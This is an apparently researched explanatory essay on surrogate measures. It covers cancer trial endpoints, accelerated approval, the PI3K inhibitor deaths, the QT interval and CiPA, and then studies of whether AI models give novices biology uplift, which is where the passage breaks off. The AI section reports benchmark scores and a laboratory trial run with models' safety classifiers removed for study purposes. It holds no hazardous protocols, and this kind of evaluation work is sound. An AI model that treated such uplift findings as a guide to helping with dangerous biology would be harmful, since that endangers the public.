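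Each point is an estimate, so a small trial can land far from the line by chance. A more careful version of the method estimates both effects together and allows for errors in those estimates when fitting the line. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 91 studies, 44 of which used a plain regression that gave larger trials more weight but ignored those errors.

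Researchers calculate the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on survival, because R² does not measure how large that effect must be. Take an invented line, *y* = 0.5*x*, where *x* and *y* are the log hazard ratios for progression and death, and trials are scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new drug with a hazard ratio of 0.70 for progression has a predicted hazard ratio of 0.84 for death. But 95% of such drugs would have a hazard ratio for death between 0.69 and 1.02, a range that includes 1, or no benefit. The threshold is a hazard ratio for progression of about 0.68, below which the whole range lies under 1. If the scatter were twice as wide, the threshold would be about 0.46.

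Kemp and Prasad distrust such thresholds because researchers can try many cut-offs until one happens to work. This objection is weaker when researchers derive the threshold from a line fitted to all the trials.

Germany's institute for assessing health care, IQWiG, sets limits for the correlation between the two effects, which is the square root of R². It treats a surrogate as valid if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, and as invalid if the upper end is 0.7 or less. In all other cases, the surrogate's validity is unclear. Kemp and Prasad call the limits arbitrary but useful, and note that even a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation in survival effects unexplained.

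### Two surrogates in breast cancer

Pathological complete response easily passes the first level of the test. In 12 randomized trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients, those with a complete response had a hazard ratio of 0.44 for relapse, progression or death, meaning that at any given time they had these events at less than half the rate of the other patients. A doctor can reasonably use a patient's response to tell her how she is likely to do.

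At the second level, the same trials gave an R² of 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.25. Drugs that produced complete responses in more patients were hardly more likely to delay relapse or death. For death alone, Kemp and Prasad give an R² of 0.24, which is still poor.

Buyse and colleagues offer three explanations. The first two are familiar from CAST. A drug can affect survival by another route, and patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever they take. The third is that doctors act on the surrogate, so a patient who still has cancer at surgery may get stronger treatment afterward. If that treatment works, patients on the less effective drug catch up, and the difference in survival shrinks or disappears even if complete response prolongs life.

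The trials may also have been too small to show a real relationship. Suppose that 30% of patients without a complete response relapse or die within five years, against 14.5% of those with one, which matches the hazard ratio of 0.44. If a drug raises the share of complete responses from 20% to 30%, and the responses cause the better outcome, relapses and deaths fall only from 26.9% to 25.4%. In a trial of 1,000 people, about the average size here, the standard error of that difference is nearly 3 percentage points, so the plot would look like noise despite the real effect. Critics also objected that the analysis covered only 12 trials and mixed different treatments and types of tumor. These are good reasons not to conclude that complete response has no effect on survival, but we still lack evidence that a drug's effect on complete response predicts longer survival.

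Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer was a much better surrogate. Across 8 trials with 21,480 patients, its correlation with overall survival was 0.90 among individual patients, and the trial-level R² was 0.85. The researchers left out one outlying trial, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. Disease-free survival has also worked well in colon cancer after surgery, where Kemp and Prasad report an R² of 0.9 across 15 trials.

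### A surrogate can stop working

In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival once looked like a nearly perfect surrogate for overall survival. An analysis of 10 trials with 1,744 patients gave an R² of 0.98, but a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the fall to better treatment after progression. In the earlier trials, doctors could offer patients whose tumors grew only drugs based on fluorouracil, an old chemotherapy, so patients who went longer before progression usually lived longer. Once doctors had several effective drugs to use after progression, a patient whose tumor grew early could still live about as long as one whose tumor grew late. The two analyses also covered different first treatments, so the newer follow-on drugs may not explain the whole fall.

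| Surrogate and outcome | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Result under the German limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response and relapse, progression or death, breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | Invalid |
| Disease-free and overall survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | Unclear |
| Progression-free and overall survival, colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) | Valid |
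| The same, later analysis | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) | Unclear |

Only the earlier colorectal result meets the German standard, and it did not last. The HER2 result narrowly misses because its interval is wide.

A surrogate can also be less reliable for a new kind of drug. Immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a tumor, sometimes makes the tumor swell with immune cells before it shrinks. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* (Saad, Coart and colleagues, 2023) cites an FDA analysis of 13 immunotherapy trials in which the R² between effects on tumor response and effects on survival was only 0.13.

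In a recent lung cancer trial, the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab lengthened the time patients lived without cancer but made little difference to their risk of death. Kret (2026), in *Adjuvant Pembrolizumab Sustains DFS Benefit in Resected NSCLC*, reports that 1,177 patients took pembrolizumab or a placebo after surgery. Median disease-free survival was 58.7 months on the drug and 43.3 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.85. The hazard ratio for death was 0.98. One possible reason is that patients who relapsed on placebo could then take a similar drug. A patient could still reasonably want pembrolizumab for the 15 extra months without cancer, even without expecting it to prolong life.

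Later treatment can distort overall survival too. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026) examined trials that gave newer hormone-blocking drugs to men with earlier stages of prostate cancer. The drugs already prolonged life in advanced disease, so men in the comparison groups should have received one when their cancer progressed. In seven trials with exact figures, 14% to 71% of them never did. Such trials can exaggerate the benefit of early treatment, because some men in the comparison group died without receiving a drug that prolongs life in advanced disease.

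Researchers do not always apply the test before endorsing a surrogate. Of the 91 studies that Belin and colleagues reviewed, 47 endorsed progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival. Only 24 of those 47 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no adequate numerical support. Cooper and colleagues found that R² values between tumor response and overall survival ranged from about 0 to 0.84, with no clear pattern by type of cancer.

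### Accelerated approval

The US FDA doesn't require a high R² for accelerated approval, a provisional approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. The drug must improve a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, and the company must follow up with a confirmatory trial. The FDA accepts pathological complete response in breast cancer as such a surrogate. Buyse and colleagues find this hard to defend statistically but reasonable in clinical practice, because full approval still requires evidence of long-term benefit.

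Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) puts the time gained at about three years per drug. It also reports that companies withdraw 15% to 20% of drugs with accelerated approval after confirmatory trials fail to show a benefit. The FDA approved one such drug, bevacizumab for breast cancer, in 2008 because it delayed progression by 5.9 months. The agency revoked the approval in 2011 after further trials found a smaller delay, no gain in survival and substantial toxicity.

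A study in *JAMA* followed cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013. According to OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*, 46 of them had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed a clinical benefit for 20 (43%), yet the FDA had given regular approval to 29 (63%), so at least nine received it without having shown a benefit by the study's standard. Companies had withdrawn another 10 (22%).

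This is possible because a confirmatory trial may measure another surrogate. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, which covers the same study, reports that the FDA based 44% of the 48 conversions to regular approval on progression-free survival and 40% on overall survival. The FDA can also skip the provisional stage and grant regular approval on a surrogate. Researchers quoted in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* object that this removes a safeguard, because the company no longer has to run a confirmatory trial.

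### The PI3K inhibitors

PI3K inhibitors block an enzyme that cancerous white blood cells need to grow. Between 2014 and 2021, the FDA approved four of them (idelalisib, copanlisib, duvelisib and umbralisib) for slow-growing lymphomas and a related leukemia. Patients with these cancers often live for many years, so investigators mostly measured tumor response or progression.

The first results for idelalisib were strong. In a randomized trial of 220 patients with relapsed leukemia, those who took it with rituximab, a standard antibody treatment, went a median of 19.4 months without progression, against 6.5 months for those on rituximab and placebo (hazard ratio 0.15). In a single-arm trial, tumors shrank in more than half of the patients with either of two types of lymphoma, and in 2014 the FDA granted accelerated approval for both uses.

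In March 2016, the company stopped three later trials because more patients were dying on idelalisib. Two of them were the confirmatory trials for the lymphoma approvals. *FDA Introductory Comments* (Gormley, 2022) lists these and three other trials that worried the agency.

| Trial | Deaths on the PI3K inhibitor | Deaths in the comparison group | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
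| Idelalisib, untreated leukemia | 12 of 157 | 4 of 154 | 3.34 (1.08 to 10.39) |
| Idelalisib with rituximab, lymphoma | 10 of 191 | 1 of 95 | 4.74 (0.6 to 37.12) |
| Idelalisib with rituximab and chemotherapy, lymphoma | 27 of 320 | 9 of 155 | 1.51 (0.71 to 3.23) |
| Duvelisib, leukemia | 80 of 160 | 70 of 159 | 1.09 (0.79 to 1.51) |
| Copanlisib, lymphoma | 56 of 307 | 32 of 151 | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.35) |
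| Umbralisib with another drug, leukemia | Not given | Not given | 1.23 (not given) |

Most of these results are weak evidence of harm on their own, since only the first interval lies wholly above 1 and the copanlisib estimate slightly favors the drug. The causes of death are stronger evidence. In the three idelalisib trials, side effects killed 40 of the 668 patients on the drug and 8 of the 404 in the comparison groups, and many of these deaths were from infections. The enzyme also helps healthy immune cells work, so blocking it can make infections more likely or make the immune system attack the liver, lungs and bowel. The FDA's *Phosphatidylinositol 3-Kinase (PI3K) Inhibitors in Hematologic Malignancies* (2022), a briefing document for its advisers, described possible harm to survival across so many trials as unprecedented in oncology.

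Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as tumor growth, but in a slow-growing cancer it can improve even when a drug kills patients, because progression is far more common than death. For example, it would improve a great deal if a drug prevented 40 patients in 100 from progressing and killed 5 others. In the umbralisib trial, the hazard ratio was 0.55 for progression or death, but above 1 for death alone.

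The doses chosen probably made matters worse. Companies aimed for doses near the highest that patients could tolerate and did little testing of lower ones. Doses of idelalisib above the approved one added side effects but no clear benefit, and a lower dose had also shrunk tumors. Across the four drugs, 15% to 35% of patients stopped treatment because of side effects.

Some specialists thought the FDA was overreacting. Furman (2022) worried that blood cancer doctors were suffering the consequences of the agency's missteps over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The harm may also have depended on which patients took the drugs. Gormley notes that younger patients and those who have had less treatment may be at greater risk from immune side effects, and one of the three halted trials enrolled people with previously untreated leukemia. A drug could shorten the lives of these patients and still help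 others who had few other options.

### Overall survival as a safety check

After the 2016 deaths, the FDA strengthened its warnings and advised against several uses of idelalisib. The company still kept the lymphoma approvals until February 2022, then gave them up because it could not enroll enough patients in a replacement trial. The makers of duvelisib and umbralisib also withdrew lymphoma uses around that time. OncLive's *ODAC Unanimously Votes to Recommend Randomized Data for Approval of PI3K Inhibitors* reports that in April 2022 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future PI3K inhibitors should have randomized data to support approval. That September they voted 8 to 4 against duvelisib in leukemia.

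The FDA then extended the lesson to other cancers in a draft guidance, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025). It recommends that investigators design every randomized cancer trial to check whether the drug shortens life, even if the trial's main endpoint is a surrogate. It also recommends that they decide in advance how large an increase in deaths they need to rule out, and look at the data early enough to protect patients. It advises limiting crossover, in which patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses, because crossover makes a difference in survival harder to detect. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in 2026.

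Investigators need data on many deaths to rule out harm. If a drug has no effect on survival, a trial needs about 460 deaths to have an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval will exclude a 30% increase in the death rate. The three halted idelalisib trials had 63 deaths in total. The draft therefore allows less demanding tests when deaths are few, such as a narrower interval or the estimate alone.

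In OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, cancer researcher Bishal Gyawali raises an objection by asking whether the FDA means to treat survival as a measure of safety or of benefit. A drug passes a safety check if patients who take it don't die sooner, even if they don't live longer.

The FDA has meanwhile continued to accept new surrogates. In January 2026, it issued a draft on using minimal residual disease, the traces of cancer that remain after treatment, for accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Buyse and colleagues had warned that doctors acting on the surrogate is a particular problem with markers of this kind, because doctors measure them repeatedly and can change treatment each time.

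### HIV and the cost of waiting

The strongest case for surrogates comes from HIV. Early in the epidemic, patients were dying while companies ran trials that counted infections and deaths. AIDS activists pressed for accelerated approval, and in June 1992 Hivid became the first drug to receive it. According to BioSpace's *FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Drives Momentum for Intractable, Fatal Diseases*, more than ten other HIV drugs followed over the next decade. All later received full approval, and no early HIV drug was withdrawn after a failed confirmatory trial.

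HIV investigators at first relied largely on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and later on viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. The causal case for viral load is stronger, because the virus drives the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. For example, the drug interleukin-2 can raise a pregnant woman's CD4 count, but nobody would expect it to protect her baby from infection unless it also reduced the virus. RPM Report's *A Milestone for Accelerated Approval* notes that the FDA still took decades to declare an HIV surrogate validated.

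The activists also came to see the limits of early access. One of them recalls in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that many of the drugs under study did not work well enough. The activists learned to design clinical trials because they needed rigorous evidence as well as faster approval.

The Institute for Progress argues in its series *Proxy Praxis* that clinical endpoints are definitive but can take years to observe. Patients may die during those years. If a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a drug would prevent a fifth of those deaths, approving it three years sooner saves 6,000 lives. If the drug instead raises deaths by a tenth, it causes 3,000 deaths in the three years before a trial reveals the harm. On these invented numbers, early approval saves lives on average if more than a third of the drugs work. But if the confirmatory trial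 takes six years, perhaps because patients who can already get the drug have little reason to enroll, a harmful drug causes 6,000 deaths and more than half of the drugs must work. The 43% in the *JAMA* study falls between a third and a half, although most of the drugs that failed to show a benefit were probably useless rather than deadly.

The speed of the confirmatory trial thus matters about as much as the quality of the surrogate. Kemp and Prasad would let regulators rely on a surrogate only after a trial that measures survival or quality of life has enrolled all its patients. They also doubt that surrogates always save time, because a company can use a surrogate to test its drug in healthier patients, whose cancer takes longer to progress but who make up a larger market. Pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug tested in newly diagnosed patients, took 40 months from first enrollment to a result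 on progression. A related drug, T-DM1, took only slightly longer to show that it improved survival in patients who had relapsed.

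## The QT interval, a marker for drug harm

The surrogates in the arrhythmia and cancer trials were supposed to show that a drug helps patients. Most measures of AI harm are supposed to show danger instead, as are some surrogates in medicine. One of these is the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that some drugs lengthen. A long QT interval is a sign of increased risk of a rare heart rhythm that can kill.

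### What the interval measures

With each heartbeat, the muscle cells of the heart's lower chambers discharge electrically and then recharge. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), the discharge appears as a sharp spike and the recharging as a low hump. The QT interval is the time from the start of the spike to the end of the hump, around 400 milliseconds (ms) in a person at rest.

The interval gets shorter as the heart beats faster, so investigators correct it for heart rate. Fridericia's formula for the corrected interval, QTc, is

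QTc = QT / ∛RR,

where RR is the time between beats in seconds. Bazett's formula uses the square root instead. At 90 beats a minute, a measured interval of 350 ms becomes 401 ms under Fridericia's formula and 429 ms under Bazett's. That gap is several times larger than the drug effects that regulators look for. The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) calls Bazett's formula inferior for adults and no longer asks for it routinely.

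Drugs usually lengthen the QT interval by blocking the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves a heart cell as it recharges. A cell that recharges too slowly can fire again before it has finished. This can set off torsades de pointes, a rapid rhythm in which the spikes on the ECG seem to twist around the baseline. Torsades often stops by itself, but it can turn into ventricular fibrillation and cause sudden death.

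Cardiologists once took a longer QT interval as a sign that a drug was protecting the heart, because cells that recharge slowly are less able to carry a circling signal. In the 1990s, the SWORD trial tested this idea with d-sotalol, a hERG blocker, in heart attack survivors whose hearts pumped poorly. Lane and Tinker report that 5.0% of patients died on the drug and 3.1% on placebo. The investigators presumed that arrhythmias caused the extra deaths but had little direct evidence. The drugs in CAST had also seemed to improve the ECG, and more patients died on them than on placebo.

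### Deaths from drugs for mild conditions

Doctors knew that some heart drugs could cause torsades, but did not expect it from a hay fever pill. According to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, physicians at a US naval hospital recognized the first case linked to the antihistamine terfenadine in 1989. Terfenadine blocks hERG strongly, but an enzyme normally converts almost all of it into a substance that does not. *Beyond Body Weight* explains that some patients were taking terfenadine with an antifungal drug, an antibiotic or grapefruit juice that inhibited this enzyme, so terfenadine built up in their blood. A study of healthy people taking terfenadine alone could easily have missed the danger. The drug left the market in 1998.

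Cisapride, a stomach drug, caused similar trouble. Between 1993 and 1999, the FDA received reports of 341 patients with a long QT interval, torsades or another serious arrhythmia after taking it, and 80 of them died. More than a third were also taking a drug that slows the breakdown of cisapride. Companies and regulators withdrew 38 drugs worldwide between 1990 and March 2006, 10 of them because they lengthened the QT interval or caused torsades. Several of these drugs treated mild conditions, for which even a small risk of death is hard to justify.

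### The 10-millisecond rule

European regulators issued the first guidance on the problem in 1997. In 2005 the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, completed its E14 guideline. The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) recommends a "thorough QT study" for most new drugs that enter the bloodstream, except those that treat arrhythmias.

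Investigators usually give the drug and a placebo to healthy volunteers and record ECGs at set times after each dose. At each time they subtract the average change in QTc on placebo from the average change on the drug, and they take the largest of these differences, *d*. The study is negative, meaning that it raises no concern, if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is below 10 ms:

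*d* + 1.645 × SE < 10,

where SE is the standard error of *d*. If *d* is 5 ms and its standard error is 2 ms, the upper end is 8.3 ms and the drug passes. If the standard error is 3.5 ms, the upper end is 10.8 ms and the same drug fails. The company therefore has a reason to measure precisely, because it has to rule out a large effect and cannot pass merely by failing to find one.

A study could also miss a real effect because the investigators measured badly. To guard against this, they give some volunteers a positive control, a drug known to lengthen QTc by about 5 ms. If the ECGs do not show the control's effect, a finding of no effect from the new drug is unreliable. The guideline also recommends testing doses well above normal, or blocking the enzymes that break the drug down, which would have exposed the problem with terfenadine.

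The 10 ms limit gives reasonable assurance that a drug's true average increase is no larger than about 5 ms, the level of concern. Drugs that add 5 ms or less do not appear to cause torsades, though the FDA says it is unclear whether they add no risk or a risk too small to detect. The evidence is inconclusive for drugs that add between 5 and 20 ms. Drugs that add more than 20 ms are much more likely to be dangerous. This is a rough trial-level association across drugs, and nobody has used it to calculate how many deaths a given QT increase will cause.

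A drug can still reach the market after a positive QT study. According to the guideline, a positive study "does not imply that the drug is pro-arrhythmic", meaning that it causes arrhythmias. Investigators usually respond by collecting more ECGs in later trials and looking for patients whose QTc exceeds 500 ms or rises by more than 60 ms. Regulators then weigh the risk against the drug's benefits and the other treatments available.

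Companies can now replace the separate study with ECGs from early trials if those trials include high enough doses. The companies model how QTc changes with the drug's concentration in the blood, and the estimate at the highest exposure expected in patients must meet the same 10 ms limit.

### Why trials cannot count the rhythm itself

*Drug-induced torsades de pointes* puts the incidence of torsades at between 0.0032 and 0.16 cases per 1,000 people a year, and the share of patients who die of it at about 10% to 20%. If the higher incidence is right and a new drug doubles it, a one-year trial would need about 147,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At the lower incidence, it would need more than 7 million in each.

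Measuring an effect on QTc takes far fewer people. Suppose each volunteer takes both the drug and the placebo, and the difference in QTc varies between volunteers with a standard deviation of 10 ms. Forty volunteers are then enough to estimate the average difference at a given time to within about 3 ms.

Torsades is rare partly because the heart has several potassium currents, and when a drug weakens one, others can compensate. Lane and Tinker call this "repolarization reserve". A patient may develop torsades only when several risk factors combine, such as an inherited weakness in a channel, a second drug and poor clearance of the first. Companies often exclude such patients from trials, which makes torsades even harder to observe.

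Records from ordinary care include more patients than trials do but can miss cases. *Comment on "The Incidence of QT Prolongation and Torsades des Pointes"* (DiSalvo, Backus and Chiang, 2021) discusses a study that found one case of torsades among 16,546 emergency patients given droperidol, a sedative. At that rate, a set of trials with 3,000 patients on the drug would have only a 17% chance of producing a case. But the researchers examined ECGs for 396 patients and computerized ECG reports for 2,431, and otherwise relied on diagnoses in the medical records, so DiSalvo and colleagues suspect that the researchers missed some cases. The FDA does not dismiss a risk suggested by a drug's ECGs just because no torsades occurred in its trials.

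### How the marker errs

The *sensitivity* of a test is the share of dangerous drugs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe drugs that it clears. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate drugs are dangerous, and a test flags all 10 of them along with 30 of the 90 safe ones. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 67%, and 30 of its 40 warnings are false alarms. *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) describes both hERG block and a longer QT interval as highly sensitive but not very specific.

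The rules seem to have kept dangerous drugs off the market. In the decade or so after the European guidance took effect, regulators and companies did not withdraw any newly approved non-cardiac drug for this reason. Reports of torsades to the FDA stopped rising around 2001 but did not fall much, perhaps because doctors still prescribed older drugs and had learned to recognize the arrhythmia.

Ranolazine, a drug for chest pain, is an example of a false alarm. It blocks hERG and lengthens QTc more at higher concentrations, yet *QT interval prolongation* reports that it prevents arrhythmias. Amiodarone also lengthens QTc but rarely causes torsades, although *Ranolazine* puts its risk well above ranolazine's.

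Verapamil, a blood pressure drug, causes a false alarm on the hERG test, but it is less clear whether it also causes one on the QT interval. *Integrating drug effects on individual cardiac ionic currents and cardiac action potentials* associates it with a longer QTc. *A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework* finds no clinically relevant lengthening and attributes much of the apparent effect to a slower heartbeat that investigators had not corrected for.

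All three drugs also block currents that carry sodium or calcium into the cell. These currents can make a slowly recharging cell fire again, so blocking them can offset the danger of blocking hERG. Researchers tested this explanation in animals with blocked hERG channels. Adding a drug that blocks the late sodium current, a small inflow that continues after the initial discharge, made torsades less common. In patients, mexiletine, which blocks the same current, partly reversed the QTc lengthening caused by quinidine, an old heart drug.

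False alarms may have kept useful medicines from patients. In the 18 months to November 1999, one large drug company found that 11 of its new compounds affected the QT interval, although it had not designed any of them to act on ion channels. It dropped eight and slowed work on the other three. Nobody knows how many of the eight would have been safe, because the company stopped developing them.

Doctors also stop paying attention when warnings are too common. *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes* cites a list of 268 drugs that lengthen QTc, of which only 68 have a known risk of torsades. It reports that doctors ignore more than 90% of computer alerts about combinations of such drugs.

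### Calibrating a new test on drugs of known risk

In July 2013, researchers and regulators proposed the Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) to predict torsades more directly. Laboratories measure how strongly a drug blocks several ion channels, and a computer model of a human heart cell calculates the combined effect. The version that Li and colleagues tested uses the hERG potassium current, the calcium current, and the peak and late sodium currents. The model calculates the net electric charge that flows during a heartbeat with the drug at one to four times the highest concentration expected in patients' blood. The drug's score is the average of these results, and a lower score means more danger.

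To calibrate the score, a team of heart specialists sorted 28 drugs into high, intermediate and low risk, using public data and their own judgment. They could do this only because patients had already taken the drugs and some had developed torsades. The modelers used 12 drugs to adjust the model and set two cut-offs. They then tested the model and cut-offs, unchanged, on the other 16, having agreed in advance what would count as good performance. This prevented them from adjusting the model until it fitted the drugs used to test it.

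They ran the test with two sets of laboratory data. Technicians measured all the channels by hand for the first set, and a machine measured every channel except hERG for the second. The table gives the probability that the score ranks a more dangerous drug above a safer one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Comparison | Measured by hand | Partly automated |
|---|---|---|
| 16 test drugs: high or intermediate risk against low | 0.89 | 0.98 |
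| 16 test drugs: high risk against the rest | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| All 28 drugs: high or intermediate risk against low | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| The same, using only the cell's recharging time | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The last row is the nearest comparison with the QT interval, though it uses the recharging time in the simulated cell rather than patients' ECGs. CiPA's main advantage was fewer false alarms. Across all 28 drugs, a warning from its score multiplied the odds that a drug had high or intermediate risk by about 8, compared with about 2.6 for a warning based on recharging time alone.

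The model still misclassified some drugs. With the hand-measured data, it rated metoprolol, a low-risk beta-blocker, as intermediate. With the partly automated data, it underestimated the risk of disopyramide, a high-risk drug, and overestimated that of domperidone. None of these errors occurred with both datasets, and for each drug, the datasets differed widely in the measured block of one current. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the laboratory measurements caused the errors, and they expect shared procedures to help. Predictions also depend on which currents are included. *Ventricular voltage‐gated ion channels* describes a study that predicted risk well using four channels but misclassified a high-risk drug as safe using only three.

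The test was also small, with only 16 drugs. The 95% interval for the first result in the table, 0.84 to 0.95, reflects only uncertainty in the scores of these drugs. Another 16 could give a noticeably different result, especially if they caused arrhythmias in ways that the model does not cover.

### What regulators accept now

CiPA has not replaced the QT interval. The FDA's 2026 guidance still relies on a hERG test in cells and a QT test in animals for most small-molecule drugs, followed by ECGs in people. A company may add a model that predicts torsades, but only as part of the evidence. The model's developers must disclose how it works, define in advance what it predicts and how they will judge it, and test it on drugs they did not use to build it. The guidance cites papers on CiPA but does not list any model as qualified. It lets companies replace the hERG or animal test with another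 method shown to be suitable.

Under the guidance, laboratories should now calibrate the hERG test itself. The test gives a safety margin, which is the concentration that blocks half the hERG current divided by the concentration of free drug in patients' blood. If a drug blocks half the current at 3,000 nanomoles per liter and patients have 100 in their blood, the margin is 30. Whether 30 is enough depends on the margins the same procedure gives for drugs with a known risk of torsades. Before using a published cut-off, a laboratory must test some of these drugs itself to show that differences in its measurements would not allow dangerous drugs to pass.

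## Biology test scores and what novices can do in a laboratory

The CiPA score for heart drugs is based on a record of which drugs had already harmed patients. Researchers who want to know whether an AI model would help someone start an outbreak have no such record. They can check only the earlier steps toward harm, such as whether a model that scores high on a biology test makes people better at biology, first at a computer and then in a laboratory. Two studies from February 2026 checked this and had very different results.

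### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a 2025 benchmark, has 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment went wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. For this reason, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a new model, treats a VCT score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

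Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. On the 107 questions without images, experts scored 21.1% even though they could look things up, partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. The expert gets the whole question right 24% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time gets 44%, so a moderate advantage in knowledge can nearly double the score.

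In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even though the virologists answered questions in their own specialties. According to Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, companies had used biology benchmarks to help rule out danger because their models knew less than experts did. Once models outscored the experts, the benchmarks could no longer serve that purpose, but a high score did not establish that a model was dangerous either. The test for hERG block in heart drugs has a similar weakness, since it flags most dangerous drugs but also many safe ones. Pharmacologists know roughly how often that test raises a false alarm, but nobody knows how often a high VCT score does.

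Newer benchmarks test longer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) combines biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on its tasks. The paper also reports one check in a real laboratory, where an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a robot used to join pieces of DNA. The robot supplied the manual skill that a novice lacks, so this result doesn't show that a novice could follow the same instructions.

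### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. Ten participants without a science background worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

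Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

*Novice Uplift*, a commentary on the study, points out that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The ratio of those rounded figures is 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably includes some statistical adjustment. Novices with AI still got about five in six answers wrong, which shows that an uplift figure can be large even when both accuracy rates are low.

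The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were not using the models to their full ability. If so, a benchmark score overstates what a novice can do with a model, even when the novice answers the same questions and does no laboratory work.

Participants in the study knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort, and a few found questions from two public benchmarks online. The effect was large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it. But the outcome was still a score on a biology test, so the study takes only a small step, from measuring what a model can answer to measuring what a person with the model can answer.

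### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomized trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The team publicly registered its main outcome before participants started work, so it could not pick a more favorable one later.

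Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, and staff taught them safety but no laboratory methods. For each task they received a goal but no protocol, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The scientists assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

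The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. The rates for single tasks below come from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

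| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Core sequence (the three middle tasks) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks and slightly worse on the main outcome. The largest difference was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance in the full sample (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. However, Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result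 is only modest evidence.

### Ahead on the steps but not at the end

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many participants completed each one. The AI group was ahead on every step except the final step in assembling DNA, which was also one of the three parts of the main outcome.

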